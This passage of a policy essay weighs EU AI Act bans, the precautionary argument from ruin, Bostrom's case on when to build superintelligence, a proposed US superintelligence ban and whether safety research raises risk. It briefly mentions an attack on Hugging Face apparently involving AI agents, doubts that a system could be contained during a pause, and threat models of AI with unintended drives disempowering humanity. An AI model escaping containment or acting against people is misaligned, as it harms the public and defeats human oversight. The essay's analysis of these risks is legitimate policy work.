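Training the model only by punishing wrong answers did nearly as well as the standard methods when the model had one try at each problem, and slightly better when it had 256. This training lowers the score of each word or symbol in a wrong answer in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave that symbol. It raises the score of every alternative in proportion to *p* times the alternative's own probability. The model therefore shifts towards alternatives to which it already gave high probability. That works well here because, before this training,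 the model could already find the right answer to 96.9% of the problems given enough tries, so it needed to become less likely to give a wrong answer on the first try.

Performance fell when Zhu and colleagues continued punishment-only training for hundreds of steps, but not when they mixed in a little reward. On a harder test, AIME 2025, punishment raised the share of problems solved within 256 tries from 46.7% to 53.3%, a gain of only two problems out of 30. The researchers tested only Qwen models, which are unusually good at mathematics for their size.

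More importantly for Cheng's argument, the study's marking program had the correct answer to each problem and punished every other answer, rather than using a finite list of prohibitions. "Give no answer except 7" is phrased as a prohibition, but whoever writes it must already know that the answer is 7. The study shows that a model can learn from punishment alone when a perfect judge is available, but not that people can list what is wrong without knowing what is right.

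*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a finding by Hamdan and Yuret that models learn much more from near misses than from random errors. If the same is true of law, the most useful prohibitions are those close to the line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct, which are also the hardest to write.

### From training to law

No program can check a company's conduct against the bans in Article 5 of the EU AI Act the way it can check arithmetic. The drafters had great trouble wording the article, and García Majado (2025), in *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act*, counts it among the provisions that changed most during the negotiations. The Commission then published long guidelines on what the bans mean, but these aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say (Future of Privacy Forum, *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*). Until the Court rules, a company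 whose practices come close to a ban has to guess whether they are legal.

A list of bans also covers only the harms foreseen when it was written. At a meeting in May 2025, the Commission asked member states whether the bans needed changing. Most of those present saw no need, and nine confirmed this in writing, according to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). This was reasonable, since there was little experience to judge by. Yet fourteen months later the EU added two bans. One state had suggested banning AI systems intended to develop or distribute malware, and the Commission answered that existing law seemed to cover the risk. Even that ban might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, if OpenAI did not build its agents for that purpose.

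Changing the list of bans in Article 5 is slow because it takes new legislation, whereas the Commission can add high-risk uses in existing areas by itself. Verfassungsblog's *Narrow Rules are not Enough* (2022) recommends general principles instead, such as negative human rights (rights not to be interfered with). Such principles would cover more unforeseen harms, but they are even harder to check than the bans.

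Bans can also be evaded. AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decision-making, points out that the EU restricts live face recognition by police but does not ban them from running it on recordings afterwards. The AI Act classes this later use as high-risk, so procedural duties would partly fill the gap, but the EU has postponed those duties to December 2027.

Evasion is also the weakest point in the comparison with training. When training makes one answer less likely, the model becomes more likely to give its next most plausible answer, which in mathematics is often right. But companies respond to a government ban on a profitable practice by turning to the next most profitable one, which may also be harmful.

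### Signs that a short list is failing

Article 5's list of prohibitions is no longer short in practice, because nobody can apply it without a much longer document. This doesn't make the bans a mistake, but a comparison of their cost with that of procedural duties should include the guidelines and the legal advice.

Complaints about practices that fall just outside a ban are a worse sign. For example, the ban on emotion recognition at work exempts medical and safety uses. If vendors begin selling stress detection to employers as a safety feature, the ban will have changed how the technology is marketed more than how it is used. Regulators can look for this by comparing what firms sold before and after a ban.

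If no authority ever fines anyone under a ban, every firm may be complying, or nobody may be checking. An authority that can demand logs and test results can find out which. An authority that has only the ban must wait for a victim to complain, and a job applicant rejected by an AI system usually doesn't know why. Legislators who want to replace procedures with prohibitions therefore still need to require at least the records that would reveal a breach.

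## Deciding not to build a dangerous AI system

The bans in Article 5 limit what companies may do with AI. Abstention goes further, because it means deciding not to build or release a system or capability at all. Supporters give two arguments for abstaining from superintelligence and often shift between them, although different evidence would refute each.

### A small chance or a likely one

The 2014 precautionary principle rests on the argument from ruin, which holds that even a small chance of extinction is unacceptable, so nobody has to show that disaster is likely. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue from likelihood instead. In *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers grow AI systems whose drives are only loosely related to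 what anyone intended, and that a superintelligence made this way would kill everyone by default. They compare the situation to a car heading for a cliff, rather than one with faulty seatbelts, and deny that they are worried about a "tail risk". They approve of society taking justified risks, and they don't ask for a proof of safety, because a proof about a program can fail on real hardware. For example, an attacker can rapidly change two rows of computer memory to alter a cell between them that the program never touched.

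A credible estimate that the risk is 1% would defeat Yudkowsky and Soares's argument but not the argument from ruin. To defeat the argument from ruin, a critic has to show that the harm would be local or recoverable, or that not building is about as dangerous as building. Pointing to other dangers does little to weaken Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, since a modest risk of extinction from something else is no reason to build a system that would almost certainly cause it.

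Evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares would show that developers can give a system the drives they intend, and that these drives last as the system becomes far more capable. Good behaviour from current models is weak evidence of this, because the claim is about vastly superhuman systems that nobody has tested. Nobody has watched such a system fail either, so "predictably", their word about everyone's death, is stronger than the evidence supports. Someone who retreats to "even 1% is too much" has switched to the argument from ruin and has to deal with its problems.

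### Repeating a small risk

Taleb and colleagues support the argument from ruin with some arithmetic. If each exposure carries a chance *p* of ruin, independently of the others, the chance of ruin at some point in *n* exposures is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

In their example, each exposure carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin. The cumulative chance reaches 50% after about 6,931 exposures and 63% after 10,000, and it keeps approaching certainty. They conclude that people must treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable.

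Repeated exposure to a risk of ruin makes ruin certain eventually only if the risk doesn't shrink too quickly. If the first risk is 0.01% and each later risk is half the one before, the total chance of ruin stays below 0.02% however many exposures there are. Ruin can be certain if the risk shrinks more slowly, but it may take a very long time. If the second risk is half the first, the third is a third of the first, and so on, the chance of ruin reaches 50% only after a number of exposures that is about 3,000 digits long.

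Anyone who applies the formula to AI therefore has to say what counts as an exposure and whether the risk is falling. Suppose each release of a leading model counts, and there are 50 a year. If each release carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of ruin, the cumulative chance of ruin reaches 50% in about 139 years. At 1 in 100, it takes about 17 months. Safety research may lower the risk per release while growing capability raises it, and the formula doesn't show which effect is larger. The first superintelligence might also be a single exposure, if it went well and then protected people from later ones. In that case, only the size of that one risk would matter.

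The same arithmetic applies to a world without superintelligence. The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach argues that something, such as a supervolcano, is certain to cause human extinction over a long enough time, and says he is more afraid of not building AI than of building it, according to Benzinga's *Delaying Artificial Intelligence The Real Existential Risk Says Joscha Bach*. Taleb and colleagues answer the supervolcano example well by arguing that life has survived natural shocks for three billion years, so the yearly risk from them must be tiny. Their argument doesn't cover nuclear war or engineered pandemics, which have no such track record.

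### Infinite harm on both sides

Taleb and colleagues measure harm by how long it lasts as well as by how much it destroys. Extinction lasts forever, so they count its harm as infinite. Multiplying infinite harm by any probability above zero gives an infinite expected harm. They take the benefits of a technology to be finite, so they conclude that no benefit could justify a risk of extinction.

Treating extinction as an infinite harm doesn't settle the decision if not building superintelligence also carries some chance of extinction. Suppose the chance is 10% with superintelligence and 1% without it. The expected harm is infinite either way, so the calculation treats 10% the same as 1%, or even 99%. Choosing whichever course makes extinction less likely would be a sensible fix, but it requires estimating the probabilities, which the infinity was supposed to make unnecessary. It is also odd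 to insist that benefits are finite, because if losing the whole future is an infinite harm, then saving it from some other threat is an infinite benefit.

The 2014 paper answers a similar argument, which defends modified crops as a way to prevent famine. Taleb and colleagues liken this to urging the poor to play Russian roulette to get out of poverty. The comparison is fair if the original problem is survivable and has other solutions, and they think hunger meets both conditions. They point out, for example, that the United States was burning over 40% of its corn crop as ethanol. For AI, the first condition fails if one of the dangers that superintelligence is supposed to prevent could itself cause extinction. The second is easier to meet, since governments can track asteroids, stockpile vaccines and negotiate over warheads without superintelligence, though these measures reduce the dangers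 without eliminating them.

Price argues for caution without treating any loss as infinite. Wrongly dismissing a catastrophic risk does far more harm than wrongly worrying about it, so he puts the heavier burden of proof on whoever wants to dismiss it. His benchmark is commercial aviation, which has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights. He treats that rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species. With eight billion people alive, a risk of 1 in 10 million means 800 expected deaths, while a risk of 1% means 80 million. Because these numbers are finite, they can be weighed against other finite numbers.

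However, nobody could show that a superintelligence met Price's limit. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers were aiming for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, but engineers told the physicist Richard Feynman that the risk was about 1 in 100. If people could disagree by a factor of a thousand about a shuttle they had already flown, they could hardly certify that a new kind of AI met a limit of 1 in 10 million. In practice, Price's limit would rule out superintelligence for a long time.

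### What delay costs

The most developed case against waiting comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to make people worry about the subject. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to dangerous surgery for a patient with severe heart disease, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure most of what kills them.

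His simplest model compares launching now with never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years left. If launching has a chance *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which holds for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would drop to about 33%.

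Bostrom then allows for waiting while safety research lowers the risk. Take a risk of extinction that starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. The best delay depends heavily on what waiting is supposed to cost:

| What waiting costs | Cost per year | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths of people now alive, in Bostrom's model | 2.5% of them | 8 months |
| Deaths of people now alive, at the current rate | 0.8% of them | 11 years |
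| Extinction from other causes | 0.1% chance (assumed) | 29 years |

The difference between the top two rows comes from a simplification. Bostrom turns 40 years of remaining life into a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, or about 200 million deaths annually. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year. Most people alive now are not close to death, so the model overstates the deaths during a short delay about threefold. Putting the current death rate into his formula changes the answer from months to about a decade, or slightly less because the rate will rise as people age.

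The bottom row leaves out individual deaths and shows when humanity's chance of survival is highest, assuming that a safe superintelligence would end the other threats. Binder (2021) weighed the dangers this way in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* and was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble. In this example, waiting no longer improves humanity's chance of survival once the risk from AI is just under 1%.

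Bostrom's argument for hurrying depends on counting only people who already exist. In the comments on the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that he would not argue this is the correct stance or the one he endorses overall. He also notes that his 2003 work found that very long delays could be worthwhile if future generations count. The paper is therefore a good answer to anyone who assumes that not building AI has no downside, but a weak case for hurrying.

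He suggests moving quickly until someone can build the system, then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it fully, because researchers will learn most from studying the real thing. This assumes they can contain the system during the pause, which the attack on Hugging Face gives some reason to doubt.

### The 2025 statement and the 2026 Act

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Nobel laureates, faith leaders and some of the field's founders signed the statement, which has no legal force. As Lord Hunt summarises it, the prohibition would last until scientists broadly agree that the work can proceed safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. The scientific condition puts the burden of proof on developers, much as the 2014 principle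 does. The condition of public support is democratic and has little to do with ruin.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, would ban superintelligence. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines this as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The ban would therefore cover a system that only matched people, while most writers use the word for something far more capable. The Act would also pause other advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had rules in place. Offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". Sanders and Casar do not appeal to Taleb.

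The bill would also ban any system with even one of six "precursor" traits, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical reading in a libertarian magazine. One trait is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Banning that capacity early makes sense if a catastrophe could follow quickly. But the sponsors describe dangers they see in existing models, both in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* and in later publicity, and Reason quotes them as saying that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". By their own account, the bill would outlaw systems already in use. Withdrawing a tool that people depend on can cause harm that never building it would not.

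Congress has not passed the bill. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass, though several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. In November Casar said he wanted a "skinny bill" in the next Congress, aimed only at AI that builds better AI, and thought some Republicans might support it.

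### Rivals and inspectors

A company can abstain on its own, without adding anything to the world, but this may not reduce the risk much. Suppose five laboratories each have an independent 10% chance of causing extinction. The chance that at least one of them does so is about 41%. If one laboratory drops out, the chance falls only to about 34%. The risk might even rise if the laboratory that dropped out was the most careful one and would otherwise have built a superintelligence that protected everyone from the rest.

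Lord Hunt complains that each company speeds ahead because the others do. He notes that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has said he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries joined in. Yudkowsky and Soares answer those who want to get there first that if every superintelligence built with present methods kills everyone, it doesn't matter whose it is. Much of the dispute about racing is about how much more likely a careful developer is than a careless one to avoid that outcome.

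Getting everyone to abstain requires enforcement, which means adding institutions. Lord Hunt cites as a precedent the Chemical Weapons Convention, which 98% of countries have ratified. It depends on a permanent organisation with inspectors, yet Syria still used chemical weapons after joining in 2013. The agency in the Sanders and Casar bill would monitor the most advanced systems throughout their life cycles, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence.

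Taleb's warning about the side effects of new measures is awkward for anyone who defends abstention as via negativa, because a pause in AI development could have side effects too. Bostrom lists several. Developers could move to secret programmes or less cooperative countries. An exemption for national security could push the work into the military. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during a pause, leading to explosive progress afterwards. A state strong enough to enforce a ban could become more totalitarian.

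People could recover from most of these harms but not from extinction, so by Taleb's reasoning the harms are worth accepting where the danger of ruin is real. The exceptions are explosive progress after a pause, which could cause the ruin that the pause was meant to prevent, and a permanent worldwide tyranny, which would be close to ruin itself. Both are reasons to prefer enforcement that is narrow and easy to end. Bostrom describes a deal in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle. Inspectors who only check whether machines are running don't need access to the models, unlike officials who supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. But these inspectors would miss small or hidden projects, and a fixed period falls well short of the lasting prohibition that the 2025 signatories want.

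### Does safety work raise the danger?

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, think that efforts to make AI safer could themselves be a harmful intervention. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would only postpone the fall until she is higher, so it would be wrong to give it to her. They argue that safety work likewise postpones AI failure, by which they mean an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people. If such a failure is bound to happen at some point, and if failures get worse as systems grow more powerful, then postponing the first one makes it worse.

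Cappelen and colleagues consider three replies, including the optimists' claim that failure is not certain because safety might improve faster than danger grows. They answer that safety depends on fallible people and requires precision that causing damage does not. However, Price's aviation figures show that fallible people can make a dangerous activity extremely safe. Airlines learned partly from crashes, but nobody would be left to learn from an AI disaster that caused human extinction.

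Another reply is to limit the damage when an AI system causes a disaster. Cappelen and colleagues accept ordinary measures of this kind, such as an antiviral against a virus that an AI system is about to release, but doubt that such measures would do much against a final catastrophe. They also concede that, in the climbing analogy, handles fixed to the rock would both prevent falls and slow them. This makes the argument much less clear for safety work that both prevents disasters and limits their damage.

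The remaining reply appeals to what people would learn from the first failure, or to the good AI would do before it. The authors think that similar reasoning applies to every later climb, and that the benefits are too speculative to rely on. But they admit in a footnote that the argument may no longer hold once the climber is high enough for any fall to kill her. If AI is already near the point where a failure could mean extinction, postponing the failure is mostly a gain. And if the climb really is doomed, the best advice is to come down, and withholding the chalk is second-best, for someone who cannot be talked out of climbing.

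Tam Hunt, a scholar at the University of California, Santa Barbara, wants to stop development toward superintelligence. He argues in the Scientific American article *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence* that imperfect safety work encourages reckless development, because everyone assumes that someone will find a solution in time. Jan Leike, then a head of safety at OpenAI, told him that nothing in the real world is perfect and that the question is what counts as "good enough". The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who doubts that anyone can control superintelligence, still thought that safety work might raise the chance of success from 1% to 2%.

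Whether that doubling is worth having depends on how much safety work encourages people to build superintelligence. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone builds it without the safety work. If safety work raised that chance to 51%, the extra danger would outweigh the gain from Yampolskiy's improvement. But if safety work raised the chance of success from 50% to 90%, it would be worth doing even if it made someone certain to build superintelligence.
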